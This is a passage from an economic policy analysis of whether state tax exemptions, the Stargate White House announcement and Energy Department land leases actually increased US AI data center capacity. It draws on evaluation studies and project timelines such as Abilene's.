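Bartik's range of 2 to 25 percent for typical incentives rests on 34 estimates from 30 American studies. He thinks many of the studies are biased toward finding an effect, which is a reason to prefer the lower part of his range for an ordinary incentive. He believes better estimates require data on many different changes in incentives across comparable areas.

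Slattery and Zidar (2020), in *Evaluating State and Local Business Tax Incentives*, compared places that won large subsidy deals with individual firms to the runners-up. The average subsidy was $178 million for 1,500 promised jobs. After a deal, employment in the firm's industry rose by roughly 1,500 jobs in the winning places relative to the runners-up. That is about the number promised, so the subsidized plants seem to have attracted few others in the same industry. Slattery and Zidar found no strong evidence of faster growth in the wider local economy. States often justify incentives for data centers by the cluster of firms that will follow, and these results give that argument little support.

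Slattery and Zidar call the evidence mixed on whether the subsidies changed firms' location decisions. Bartik argues that most deals go to firms that would have come anyway. Slattery's earlier research found that deals affect where the largest establishments locate, while the economist Evan Mast found that tax exemptions for mobile firms within New York State had limited effects. An AI campus is very large and fairly mobile, so neither result settles whether subsidies would affect where one is built.

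### Where Virginia's 90 percent came from

Virginia exempts servers, generators, cooling equipment and similar purchases from sales tax if a data center invests at least $150 million and creates 50 jobs, with lower thresholds in distressed areas. JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) put the tax savings from fiscal year 2010 to 2017 at about $417 million. It estimated that the exemption induced up to 90 percent of the economic activity of the data centers that used it.

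JLARC's economists, from the University of Virginia, made that estimate without comparing Virginia with anywhere else. They first calculated that the exemption was worth 21 percent of the data centers' operating costs over 20 years. They then applied a scale developed by Bartik, which converts the size of an incentive relative to a firm's costs into the share of activity it induces, so a very large incentive gives a very large share. JLARC warned that the calculation ignored every other reason for choosing a site, and that nobody can verify what executives were thinking. Yet in the same report, JLARC assumed a share of 90 percent, the top of the range, when it estimated the exemption's benefits, including 7,665 jobs a year.

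The 21 percent depends heavily on which costs JLARC counted. Virginia's sales tax is at most 7 percent, including the local and regional shares, so a data center can't save more than 7 percent of what it spends on equipment. That saving can equal 21 percent of operating costs only if those costs are no more than a third of the spending on equipment. JLARC also calculated that the exemption cost the state 3.3 percent of capital investment, compared with 2.4 percent for the average Virginia incentive, which makes it only about 1.4 times as generous. If the average incentive tips between 2 and 25 percent of firms, one 1.4 times as large is unlikely to tip 90 percent.

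The exemption arguably deserves more weight than 3.3 percent suggests. A server costs about the same everywhere, so its price does not affect a firm's choice between sites, but the tax on it does if a rival state has no such tax. If two sites have equally good power and land, the tax could be the largest remaining difference between them. All the data center representatives JLARC interviewed said that the exemption had been the deciding factor when sites had similar costs.

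It is unclear how often sites are that similar, and the representatives work for companies that save money from the exemption. The 90 percent figure didn't come from their statements, though the statements may have made it easier to believe. Data centers using the exemption accounted for 72 percent of announced data center investment in Virginia, so more than a quarter apparently came from projects that did without it. These projects may have had stronger reasons to be in Virginia than the others did, and some may have been too small to qualify. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the state would have lost nearly all its large projects without a tax break.

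### What became of the 90 percent

Georgia's first evaluation of its own exemption, in 2022, used Virginia's 90 percent figure because too few firms had claimed Georgia's exemption for the researchers to publish the data. The two states' matching figures therefore come from a single estimate. The Georgia evaluation also omitted JLARC's qualifier, "up to."

JLARC was more cautious in 2024, when it wrote that the exemption "likely affects" decisions about location and expansion, and that its exact importance is impossible to determine. The summary of the 2024 report also gives a figure of 90 percent, but this is the share of the industry that uses the exemption, and a firm can use a tax break without needing it. The 74,000 jobs that JLARC attributed to data centers likewise cover the whole industry, including any data centers that would have come to Virginia without the exemption.

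The 2024 report also notes that every large American data center market outside California and northern New Jersey is in a state that exempts data centers or has no sales tax. JLARC observes that these two markets are small given how close they are to Silicon Valley and Wall Street. The absence of an exemption may be part of the reason, but California also has expensive electricity. Watten and colleagues note that the state's average electricity price rose nearly 40 percent in the early 2020s, largely because of wildfire costs. A comparison of two states with all the others can't separate the effect of the tax from that of electricity prices.

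By 2025, studies focused mainly on the cost of Virginia's data center exemption. JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2025* (2025) counted $5 billion of spending on 97 incentives over ten years, and data centers received 53 percent of it, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025). These figures measure what the state gave up and don't show how many data centers it gained. Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd* (2026) used JLARC's findings to rank the exemption as the state's second-best incentive, with about $6 of labor income for every $1 in exemptions.

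That ranking isn't independent evidence that the exemption attracts data centers, because any such return depends on how much activity the analyst credits to the tax break. JLARC's 2019 estimate of 72 cents in state revenue per dollar assumed that 90 percent of the activity was due to the exemption. If it had assumed 30 percent, the estimate would have been 24 cents.

### Newer estimates from Georgia and Minnesota

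In 2025 Justice and Shepherd replaced Georgia's borrowed figure with their own estimate. They used records of 34 data centers that had used or applied for the exemption, and a commercial database of data centers in all 50 states. Using an econometric model that allows for competition from surrounding states, they attributed 30 percent of data center construction in Georgia to the exemption and estimated that the other 70 percent would have happened anyway. Justice and Shepherd's *Tax Expenditure Evaluation* (2025) used a similar approach for Minnesota, where the share attributed to the exemption fell from 50 percent in 2013 to 24 percent in 2024.

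These are better estimates for data centers than a general review or a lookup on a scale, but they are still weak. The same two researchers used the same database for both states, so the similarity of the recent figures is only weak confirmation. Of the 347 Georgia data centers in that database, 249 were only announcements. If the model counts those, it may partly measure where developers file paperwork. The tables for Minnesota show no economic impact from construction in 2022, 2023 or 2024, so the 24 percent for 2024 doesn't describe a building boom like the one under way in Georgia.

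Exemptions may lose their effect as neighbouring states copy them, as Justice and Shepherd suggest, but they don't have to. In the earlier example, the exemption accounted for 50 of Georgia's 400 megawatts, or 12.5 percent, while the neighbour had none. If the neighbour copies it, each state might have 350 megawatts. If Georgia then repealed its exemption alone, it would fall to 300, so the exemption accounts for 50 of its 350 megawatts, or 14 percent. The neighbour's exemption reduces Georgia's capacity, but not the amount Georgia would lose by repealing its own.

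The researchers' other explanation is that a market such as Northern Virginia grows quickly on its own once it has skilled workers and suppliers. Georgia may have reached that stage. Firms also tend to consider incentives late, after drawing up a shortlist based on electricity, infrastructure and the risk of natural disasters, so a tax break can only affect which of the already suitable sites they choose.

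### From a state's gain to the country's

All these estimates concern whether a data center goes to a particular state, and none shows whether it would have been built anywhere without the tax break. JLARC counted 34 states with a sales tax exemption for data centers and four more with no sales tax, so a firm that loses its exemption in one state can usually avoid the tax in another. Walczak (2025) writes in *State Taxation of Data Centers* that exempting servers follows a general principle of not taxing what businesses buy to produce something else.

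The table applies the published shares to a 1-gigawatt campus over its first two years and gives the results in gigawatt-years. A sales tax exemption does little to make a project open sooner, so the table uses zero for the acceleration, m. The last column assumes, purely for illustration, that nine in ten of the tipped projects would otherwise have gone to another American state. Neither column deducts displacement.

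| Source of the tipping share | Share | Gain to the state | Gain to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartik, low end | 2% | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Justice and Shepherd, Minnesota in 2024 | 24% | 0.48 | 0.048 |
| Bartik, high end | 25% | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| Justice and Shepherd, Georgia | 30% | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| Justice and Shepherd, Minnesota in 2013 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| JLARC, Virginia | 90% | 1.80 | 0.180 |

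Even Virginia's 90 percent gives a national gain of less than a tenth of the campus's 2 gigawatt-years. The nine in ten could be too high for AI training, which doesn't need to be near its users and could move abroad more easily than cloud services. Together, the states' exemptions also make the United States cheaper relative to other countries. Comparisons between states can't detect that effect, because it raises capacity in the comparison states too.

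### Changes in the rules

A change in the rules can serve as a natural experiment if it affects some projects but not others that are similar. In an early example from 2020, Virginia lowered the exemption's thresholds in distressed areas to $75 million of investment and 10 jobs, but very few data centers have qualified under the new terms. This fits the bottleneck argument, since many of these areas lack high-voltage lines and large, flat sites, according to JLARC. Mecklenburg County, an exception, attracted Microsoft mainly because it already had a suitable site when the company was looking.

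Florida's rule is more useful for studying large projects. Justice and Shepherd report that since August 2025 only data centers with at least 100 megawatts of critical IT load have been eligible for the state's exemption. If the exemption affects developers' plans, plans for 90-megawatt data centers should become rarer in Florida than in other states, while plans for slightly more than 100 megawatts should become more common. Some of that shift would come from developers enlarging their projects to qualify, which would add capacity, and some from smaller projects leaving the state. A researcher would have to follow individual projects to tell the two apart. The result would be weak evidence about gigawatt campuses, which are far above the threshold.

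Harpel (2026), an incentives consultant, lists Ohio, Arizona and Illinois as states with a recent suspension or moratorium on incentives for data centers, and Texas and North Carolina as studying cuts. Comparing states that withdrew their incentives with states that kept them could show how many projects depend on the tax break. But a legislature may withdraw incentives because a boom has made them expensive, and the state's data center capacity might keep growing fast for a while regardless. Developers can also rush to qualify before a deadline. A single building takes 12 to 18 months to construct, so new applications should change well before capacity does.

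Oregon's one-year moratorium allows a comparison within one state. According to Albertine and Held, it excludes data centers from property tax breaks in standard enterprise zones but leaves two other programs open to them. Data centers account for $15.4 billion of investment in one of those programs, the long-term rural zones, compared with $3.1 billion in standard zones. If projects move from standard zones to rural ones, subtracting the change in one from the change in the other would count those projects twice. The change in total building across Oregon would be a better measure of what the state lost.

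Local bans on construction have the same problem on a smaller scale. Watten and colleagues report that many cities and towns have enacted moratoria or resisted projects. Blocked developers are likely to go to counties just across the border, which would otherwise make a natural comparison group. Towns also seldom ban data centers until someone proposes one, so places with bans probably had more projects coming than places without. Totals of blocked or delayed investment, which run to tens of billions of dollars, don't deduct what developers built elsewhere.

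The Texas pause on grid approvals for data centers, which began in August 2026, could be more informative than any of these because it concerns power and affects one of the largest markets. Comparing projects approved shortly before the pause with similar ones that just missed approval would show how much time an approval saves. Developers who saw the pause coming may have hurried their best projects through, which would exaggerate the difference. Developers who missed approval may turn to on-site gas, which would reduce it.

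The pause could also test which input is scarce. If chips limit the total, the chips that Texas sites can't use should go to other sites. If about three-quarters of ready sites are American, about the same share of those chips would stay in the country, and the national loss would be about a quarter of the Texas loss. If power is short everywhere, other sites can't absorb the chips, and the national loss should be close to the full Texas loss. Neither result would show up in completed capacity within a few months.

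Federal rules on connecting large loads are harder to evaluate, since a rule that applies nationwide on one date leaves few places for comparison. Most of Texas has its own grid, largely outside federal jurisdiction, and would be the natural comparison without its own pause. Researchers could instead check whether a faster process helps most in regions that previously had the longest waits. Demand may also be growing fastest in those regions, so the study would need good data on projects that were already in the queue.

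### What the 2026 papers measure

Recent econometric papers on data centers mostly study their effects. Watten and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowers residential electricity prices by about 0.4 percent, because a big new customer spreads a utility's large fixed costs over more electricity. They use a highway plan as an instrument for data center capacity. The plan predicts capacity fairly weakly, but a test that remains valid with weak instruments still rejected a price increase. They caution that supply shortages could reverse the effect. Their data end in 2024, before the worst of the current waits for turbines and transformers.

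In *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, Ma (2026) examines whether counties gain power plants after data centers arrive. Using county data from 2010 to 2024, she links a 2.7-fold increase in data center floor area to about 3 megawatts of new generating capacity in the same county, or 2 megawatts after limiting the influence of extreme values. That is small compared with the more than 100 megawatts a modern data center can draw, although the grid can bring power from other counties. Estimated new capacity jumps three years after a county's first data center, about as long as a power plant takes to build, but the margin of error includes zero. The relationship is positive in the West and negative in the Northeast.

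Other 2026 papers that Ma cites find that private employment rises by 3.5 to 5 percent in counties that get their first large data center. None of these papers estimates how much data center capacity a government policy adds. The Georgia and Minnesota evaluations come closest to doing so, but they cover only one kind of tax break in two states.

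## Project histories: Stargate and the White House announcement

Too few AI campuses approach a gigawatt for a statistical study, which needs many comparable projects. A researcher can instead list the firms' commitments to a single campus by date and see which came before the government acted. Stargate is the obvious project to start with. President Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. ENR's *OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank Vow to Invest $500B for More US Data Centers* describes it as a private joint venture that pledged up to $500 billion, some of it from MGX, a Middle Eastern investment fund. The event is close to a pure case of convening because the partners were to supply the money themselves.

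### What dates can show

A developer commits to a data center in steps. It secures land and power, applies for permits, signs a tenant, borrows money and breaks ground, and someone orders the chips. A government act can't have caused a step that came before it. The act may still have made the project larger or faster, so it also matters when the developer set the planned size and opening date. If the developer expected 1 gigawatt by mid-2026 both before and after the act, the act probably changed neither the size nor the date.

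Dates can be misleading evidence of whether the government influenced a project. Firms act on what they expect, so an order placed in December 2024, after Trump had won the election, may be partly due to the incoming administration even though it came before the White House announcement. Companies also announce decisions weeks or months after making them, so a decision can look like a response to an event that came after it. And a step taken after the announcement may not have resulted from it, since any data center that goes ahead gets its loans and chips at some point.

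The choice of project also affects the findings. Politicians like to announce something tangible, so the flagship of a new program is often a project that was already well advanced. Its history will then show less government influence than the histories of later projects might.

### Abilene's first two buildings

Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency mining company, is the developer of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. The table combines Epoch AI's dates with company announcements and press reports. The information on turbine orders comes from Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*, which infers from the size of the orders that most or all of the turbines were for this site.

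| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2022 | A 200-megawatt substation is built |
| End of May 2024 | Land clearing for the first two buildings |
| June 2024 | Construction begins; OpenAI and Oracle announce a deal for servers at the site |
| July 2024 | Crusoe announces 200 megawatts, with plans for 1.2 gigawatts |
| October 2024 | $3.4 billion of financing for the first two buildings |
| December 2024 | Crusoe orders 10 gas turbines |
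| **January 21, 2025** | **White House announcement** |
| March 2025 | Crusoe announces the start of construction on six more buildings |
| May 2025 | $11.6 billion of financing for those six |
| June 2025 | First Nvidia racks arrive; Crusoe orders 19 more turbines |
| September 2025 | First building fully operational |
| November 2026 | All eight buildings operational (estimate) |

The first two buildings were under way before the White House announcement, so it did not cause them to be built. Crusoe (2024) announced in October, three weeks before the election, that their financing was complete and that a large cloud company had leased all the space for the long term. Data Center Dynamics identified the tenant as Oracle. Given this timing, even the expectation of a Trump presidency is an unlikely cause. In January 2025, Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing*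 (2025) reported a $2.3 billion construction loan arranged by JPMorgan Chase. The loan may have closed shortly before or after the White House event, but by then builders had been on the site for half a year.

### When the other six buildings became certain

The history of phase two's six buildings, which hold three-quarters of the campus's computing power, is less clear. The plan for them dates to at least July 2024, when Crusoe (2024) said the first phase would expand to 1.2 gigawatts. Norton Rose Fulbright (2024), the law firm that represented Crusoe, also described the first two buildings as part of a 1.2-gigawatt project. In October 2024, Data Center Dynamics relayed a report from The Information that OpenAI was negotiating to rent the entire site, which would reach just under a gigawatt by mid-2026. The Decoder's account relied on the same report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

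The plan and the negotiation don't establish that Crusoe had committed to the expansion before the White House event. Crusoe announced the start of construction eight weeks after the event, according to insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025), but work on the site may have started earlier. Epoch estimates that buildings 3 and 4 began operating around late May 2026 and that they took about as long as the first building, which took 16 months from land clearing. Clearing would then have started around January 2025, and Crusoe would probably have decided on it before the event. But the estimate could easily be off by a month or two.

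Texas, not the federal government, issued the air permits. According to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*, the developers obtained permission in 2024 for 10 gas turbines and 62 diesel generators under minor permits, which require no environmental study or public notice. Data Center Dynamics and Cleanview date the application for the 360-megawatt gas plant to January 2025, so the exact date is uncertain. The developers later applied for a major permit for 41 more turbines. James Doty, who spent nearly 30 years at the state regulator, told Floodlight he doubted the expansion was a last-minute decision. The major permit was still pending in spring 2026, when buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above, so phase two construction did not wait for it.

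Hemmadi (2025), in *Crusoe lands US$11.6B in financing for OpenAI’s biggest data centre*, reported the financing in May 2025, four months after the White House event. The event therefore fell between the negotiations for phase two and the financing, and it could have helped the negotiations lead to funding.

The White House announcement didn't change the schedule. In October 2024 the target for the whole site was mid-2026, and in March 2025 Crusoe's target for phase two was still mid-2026. By July 2026 only half the campus was running, with 412 megawatts of IT power. Oracle said on September 10 that it had delivered 618 megawatts to its customer. Epoch estimates a date of November 1 for the last two buildings, which would put phase two about four months behind the schedule set before the announcement. The delay might have been longer without the president's support, but the dates give no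 evidence that he sped up the project.

Phase two has 618 megawatts of IT power and had supplied about 0.12 gigawatt-years by November 1, 2026. The announcement can have added at most that much at Abilene by then, and only if no one would have built any of the six buildings without it. A generous but more realistic guess is that the announcement brought the buildings forward by three months. That would add 0.15 gigawatt-years in total, the last of it in early 2027, before any deduction for displacement.

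The announcement may have had more influence on who controls the compute. According to Data Center Dynamics, Oracle was originally going to lease the site and pass it on to Microsoft, which would provide it to OpenAI. Microsoft's role was largely nominal and let it keep its title as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. After January 2025, the contract is believed to have moved to Stargate, without Microsoft as an intermediary. OpenAI was to use the chips under either arrangement.

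Texas's minor permits for the gas plant are a more likely case of government help saving time. The old substation could supply the first two buildings, but in January 2026 the gas plant was ready and the new 1-gigawatt substation was still unfinished. Cleanview thinks the turbines may have let the campus start large training runs before the full grid connection was available. Crusoe told Floodlight that it would use the turbines only for backup, in which case the permits saved less time.

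### The expansion that changed hands

OpenAI and Oracle had planned to enlarge the campus further, to about 2.1 gigawatts, and land clearing for the extra buildings began in November 2025. On March 7, 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the two companies had dropped the expansion after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta was already considering the site, with help from Nvidia. Gardizy and Kruppa reported in *Microsoft in Talks to Lease Large Texas Data Center Site* that Microsoft was also in advanced talks. On March 27, O'Brien (2026) reported that Microsoft was taking over the project.

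A new tenant emerged less than three weeks after the first report of the cancellation, and at least two of the world's richest companies wanted the site. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects 672 megawatts of IT power there by November 2027, or about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

This bears on the tipping probability, q. Suppose the White House event persuaded OpenAI to go ahead with phase two in early 2025. If OpenAI had walked away, Crusoe would still have had a site with power on the way, and another company would probably have leased it within months. So the event could have changed OpenAI's decision and still added little compute.

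The case has limits as evidence. The site was next to a working campus, and a bare field with no power would have attracted less interest. Demand may also have been stronger in 2026 than at the start of 2025, though OpenAI already wanted the whole campus by October 2024. Microsoft's lease also doesn't show that total compute stayed the same, since OpenAI took its own plans to other locations. If power was the limit, losing the site would have reduced the country's capacity, and the competition for it shows how much firms will pay for a site that has power. Government help that creates more such sites could therefore add a good deal of compute, even where help in finding a tenant adds none.

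### Six later sites

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found construction or site work at six other American locations in April 2026. The capacities in the table measure total facility power.

| Site | Developer | Work began | Planned gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Q3 2025 | 2.0 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy (SoftBank) | Q3 2025 | 1.2 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Q4 2025 | 2.2 |
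| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Q4 2025 | 1.4 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | Q4 2025 | under 0.3 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Q1 2026 | 1.3 |

All six started after the White House event, so the timing doesn't rule out the event as a cause. But the search for sites had begun earlier. In October 2024 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that the company would get more involved in finding data centers and chips. She had already told shareholders that Microsoft was moving too slowly. The Stargate name also predates the administration. heise online's *AI monster project Stargate is already under construction* cites reports from March 2024 of a Stargate project with Microsoft as the partner.

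Several of these sites are part of a July 2025 contract between OpenAI and Oracle for another 4.5 gigawatts. OpenAI will reportedly pay Oracle $30 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*. Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* lists Shackelford County, Doña Ana County and a site in the Midwest as part of that deal.

Vantage cleared land in Shackelford County in August 2025 and announced the campus that month as its own $25 billion project, called Frontier. OpenAI named it as a Stargate site in September. Counting Frontier as new capacity in September would credit the Stargate announcement with work that Vantage had already begun. However, Vantage may well have had the Oracle contract in mind when it broke ground, so OpenAI's demand could still be the reason for the campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* estimates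 that the first building will start operating in August 2027.

Of the Stargate sites, Milam County is most plausibly a result of the partnership Trump announced, because a SoftBank company, SB Energy, owns the land and buildings. According to Baxtel's *OpenAI Stargate*, an OpenAI affiliate signed 15-year leases in January 2026, months after work had started. Starting before the leases were signed carried little risk for SB Energy, since OpenAI had publicly named the site the previous September and SoftBank was a partner in the venture. Without SoftBank, OpenAI would have needed another landlord, and it had found several at the other sites.

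These histories could change as the sites develop and plans keep growing. In Doña Ana County, contractors finished the frame of the first building in October 2026, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents there by late 2028. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a lease in August that would by itself exceed the seven existing sites combined. The Department of Energy's planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, is the same size and also involves SoftBank. If it is the same project, the government's role goes well beyond hosting an announcement.

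### $500 billion announced, $31 billion running

By September 2025 the partners had announced sites for nearly 7 gigawatts at a cost of more than $400 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate*. In April 2026 Epoch put the total at over 9 gigawatts by 2029. In November 2026 only Abilene was running in the United States, with about 1.2 gigawatts of facility power, or 12 percent of Stargate's 10-gigawatt goal. Epoch estimates its capital cost at $31.2 billion, or 6 percent of the planned $500 billion.

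The two percentages differ because Abilene cost about $26 billion per gigawatt, while the announced totals imply $50 billion. At Abilene's cost, 10 gigawatts would take about $260 billion. The announced $500 billion may include power plants, replacement chips or running costs that Epoch leaves out, or the partners may have picked a round number. Either way, the announced spending is a poor guide to how many gigawatts it will buy.

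The pledge runs for four years, and Epoch's figure excludes money spent on unfinished buildings, so the other 94 percent isn't necessarily a failure. But the partners also said they would deploy $100 billion "immediately", and eleven months later the completed part of Abilene had cost $7.8 billion, all for two buildings already under construction before the event. The six later buildings, which make up phase two, account for the remaining $23.4 billion in Epoch's figure. Even if the White House announcement caused all of phase two, it was responsible for at most 5 percent of the announced sum being in operation by November 2026.

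Estimates of how much capacity is running are also uncertain. Epoch's April report counted four buildings at Abilene as operational. Oracle then said that only 200 megawatts was running, and Epoch changed the operational date for two of the four buildings to late May.

### The case for convening

A campus of this size needs a tenant, a builder, lenders and a buyer for the chips. Each has reason to wait until the others have committed, so a project that would be profitable for all of them can stall. A company that makes a public promise beside the president would be embarrassed to back out, which may give the others the confidence to sign. The promise may also reassure foreign investors and discourage officials from obstructing the project. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Sam Altman of OpenAI both credited the administration at the event.

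If the announcement gave investors confidence, the effect should appear in the financing of phase two. Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure joined Crusoe in funding both phases. The first phase raised $3.4 billion for two buildings, or $1.7 billion each, and the second raised $11.6 billion for six, or $1.9 billion each. JPMorgan led the lending both times. Its first loan covered about 68 percent of the cost. CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project* puts the second loan at $7.1 billion, which is about 61 percent. Interest rates would be a better measure, but there is no sign in these figures that lenders became more generous. Total funding more than tripled, which could reflect confidence in the president or the larger number of buildings.

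The announcement also did not solve later financing problems, which were one reason OpenAI and Oracle gave up the Abilene expansion. Confidence may not have been scarce across the industry. An analysis of Anthropic's buildout, featured in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* in August 2026, suggested that financing was unlikely to be the bottleneck.

Foreign capital could matter most to the case for the United States, because money that would otherwise have gone to Asia or the Gulf needn't displace other American projects. ENR reports that Son committed $100 billion to American data centers, but the commitments with dates are much smaller so far. Oladimeji (2026), in *SB Energy to Build and Operate OpenAI's 1.2GW Stargate Data Center*, reports that SoftBank and OpenAI each put $500 million into SB Energy. SoftBank will also have spent money on construction in Milam County and Lordstown, so $500 million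 understates its contribution. At Abilene, though, the named investors and the lender were American and had joined the project before Stargate did.

There is little evidence that the announcement gave the projects political cover. In Abilene, construction was already under way and the state's governor welcomed the industry. Elsewhere, Lordstown banned future data centers and residents opposed the Michigan site. By November 2026, opposition to data centers had become a major issue in the midterm elections. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* names the incoming governor of Texas among the candidates who promised tighter scrutiny. OpenAI responded by giving up non-disclosure agreements with public officials, and Friar said it would keep building. The president's support may have helped with federal agencies, but it may even have worsened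 local opposition by drawing attention to projects that developers had previously kept quiet.

The evidence is weakest for the claim about coordination. OpenAI and Oracle were already working together at Abilene before the event. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the three partners argued for months afterwards about who would control the data centers. OpenAI "in practice" abandoned the joint venture and made separate deals with Oracle, SoftBank and others. It now calls Stargate an umbrella for its compute strategy. The data centers are coming from those separate deals, not from the joint structure that the president announced. The deals also show that the relationships survived, and the White House event may have strengthened the one with SoftBank.

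A history of these projects could miss effects elsewhere. If the announcement frightened Meta or Google into building faster, the extra compute would be at their sites and would not show up in the dates at Abilene.

### Why firms' explanations don't settle it

Altman and Son had good reason to credit the administration regardless of how much it had helped. They were standing next to a president whose agencies decide on permits, export licences and tariffs, and they had nothing to lose by praising him.

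It would be equally wrong to treat a company's silence about the government as evidence that the government did nothing. In a joint press release with Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure announcing the financing of phase two, Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, said that the project would "simply not be possible" without those two firms (Crusoe, 2025). Companies thank the partners they make announcements with, and a firm trying to raise private money has little reason to tell investors that its project depends on political favor.

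Firms also get simpler facts wrong. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said at the White House that ten buildings were under construction, but Crusoe's announcements show two. In March 2026 Oracle called reports about Abilene "false and incorrect", but Tom's Hardware noted that the statement didn't address whether Oracle had dropped the expansion. Microsoft took over the site 18 days later. Kirkland & Ellis, an outside firm that worked on the financing, added to the confusion by describing Stargate as a federal government initiative.

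Ellison told the audience that Oracle had been working with OpenAI for a while and that the data centers were "actually under construction". His statement carries more weight because it went against his interest in letting the president take credit for starting the first Stargate campus. He had the number of buildings wrong, but satellite images and Crusoe's financing confirm the rest.

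## Comparing sites: federal land, private land and other countries

The dates at a single campus can show that a step came before a government act, but not how long the same campus would have taken on federal land or in Germany. A site comparison puts projects that received some kind of help next to similar projects that didn't. If the projects really are similar, the difference in building time estimates the acceleration, m. The method can't measure the tipping share, q, because unbuilt projects have no building time.

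### What makes two sites comparable

The campuses compared should be similar in size, use the same kind of power and have developers with similar funding and experience. A 100-megawatt building next to an existing substation will normally open sooner than a gigawatt campus that needs its own power plant, whoever owns the land. A difference in power source alone can hide a policy's effect. Among the American projects that Phillips-Robins and colleagues examined, those with on-site power started up a year sooner on average than those relying on the grid.

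Build times also need to be measured from the same step. Phillips-Robins and colleagues contrast Abilene, which powered up its first phase in 13 months, with a smaller data center in Mumbai that took the company Colt six years to open. But Colt's six years run from its purchase of the land, and Abilene's 13 months from about the start of work on the site. An appendix to the same paper lists a Colt project in Mumbai at roughly three and a half years. If this is the same data center, the choice of starting date accounts for about two and a half of the six years. The choice of end date matters just as much, since a large campus may run its first chips years before it reaches full capacity.

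Unfinished projects are harder to account for. Suppose ten campuses have started on federal land. Four have opened, after 12, 18, 24 and 30 months, an average of 21. Six are still under construction: one started 15 months ago, two 20 months ago and three 36 months ago. The average leaves out all six, including the three that have already taken longer than any of the finished ones.

Survival analysis, a method best known from medical trials, uses all ten. A campus that started 15 months ago counts as waiting until month 15 and then leaves the calculation, because nobody knows yet what it will do next. Each time a campus opens, the researcher multiplies the share still waiting by the fraction of the remaining campuses that did not open:

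**9/10 × 7/8 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.47**

By this estimate, 47 percent of campuses have not opened after 30 months, so the median campus takes 30 months to open. Cancelled projects need to be treated separately because they will never open, and counting them as unfinished would make a program look more successful than it is.

### The Energy Department's four sites

In April 2025, the Department of Energy named 16 federal sites that might host AI data centers. It wanted the first data centers to be operating by the end of 2027 (Axios, 2025). Construction was to start by the end of 2025, according to the industry group DCC's comments to the department. On July 24, 2025, the department narrowed the list to four sites (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025), and it then invited proposals for each.

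| Site | Proposals invited | Proposals due | Latest confirmed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | September 2025 | November 7, 2025 | Deadline for applications |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | September 30, 2025 | December 1, 2025 | Deadline for proposals |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | September 30, 2025 | December 6, 2025 | Amentum chosen to negotiate a lease, July 20, 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | November 4, 2025 | January 30, 2026 | Partnership announced, July 29, 2026 |

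Most of these dates come from the law firm Perkins Coie, which dates the Paducah invitation to October 31, while POWER dates it to November 4. Either way, the deadline for Paducah offers fell after the date by which the department had hoped construction would be under way.

It is unclear whether Idaho or Oak Ridge has a developer. According to Mondaq, the Idaho office planned to announce its selection on December 19, 2025, and expected projects to be viable without direct government funding. *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (Erblat and Merzbach, 2026) reports that the department passed over Idaho in December 2026 when it picked those three states as possible hosts. That is a separate program, so the decision is not evidence about the AI lease.

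Paducah, with a planned 1.8 gigawatts of utility capacity and about 1.2 gigawatts of computing, is the most advanced of the four, but sources differ on its completion date. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) says construction should finish in 2031. The partners' announcement, as reported by POWER, gives 2032 for the full campus, and so does *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026). Both dates could be right if builders finish in 2031 and the last servers start up the following year. The first chips could come online much earlier than either date, because NextEra, the energy company that will own the power plants, plans to add generation in stages.

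In July 2026 Brookfield was still talking with possible customers about using the space, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). Kentucky's utility regulator also had to approve the power supply agreement, so federal ownership of the land didn't free the project from state control. A Brookfield spokesperson estimated that 30 percent of the $100 billion would go toward building the data center and its power supply. The other 70 percent would buy servers, chips and other equipment that Brookfield's customers could install almost anywhere.

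According to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*, Amentum still needed a lease, permits, safety and security reviews and other federal approvals after it was selected for the Savannah River site. Private developers are also interested in the region. Van Brimmer (2026), in *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border*, counts 12 projects planned in the river's basin in December 2026, at least 11 of them separate from the federal campus. These other projects could serve as a comparison group for the lease, and they make it more likely that somebody would have built in the area without it. However, many such projects are never built.

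### Land is cheap and power is not

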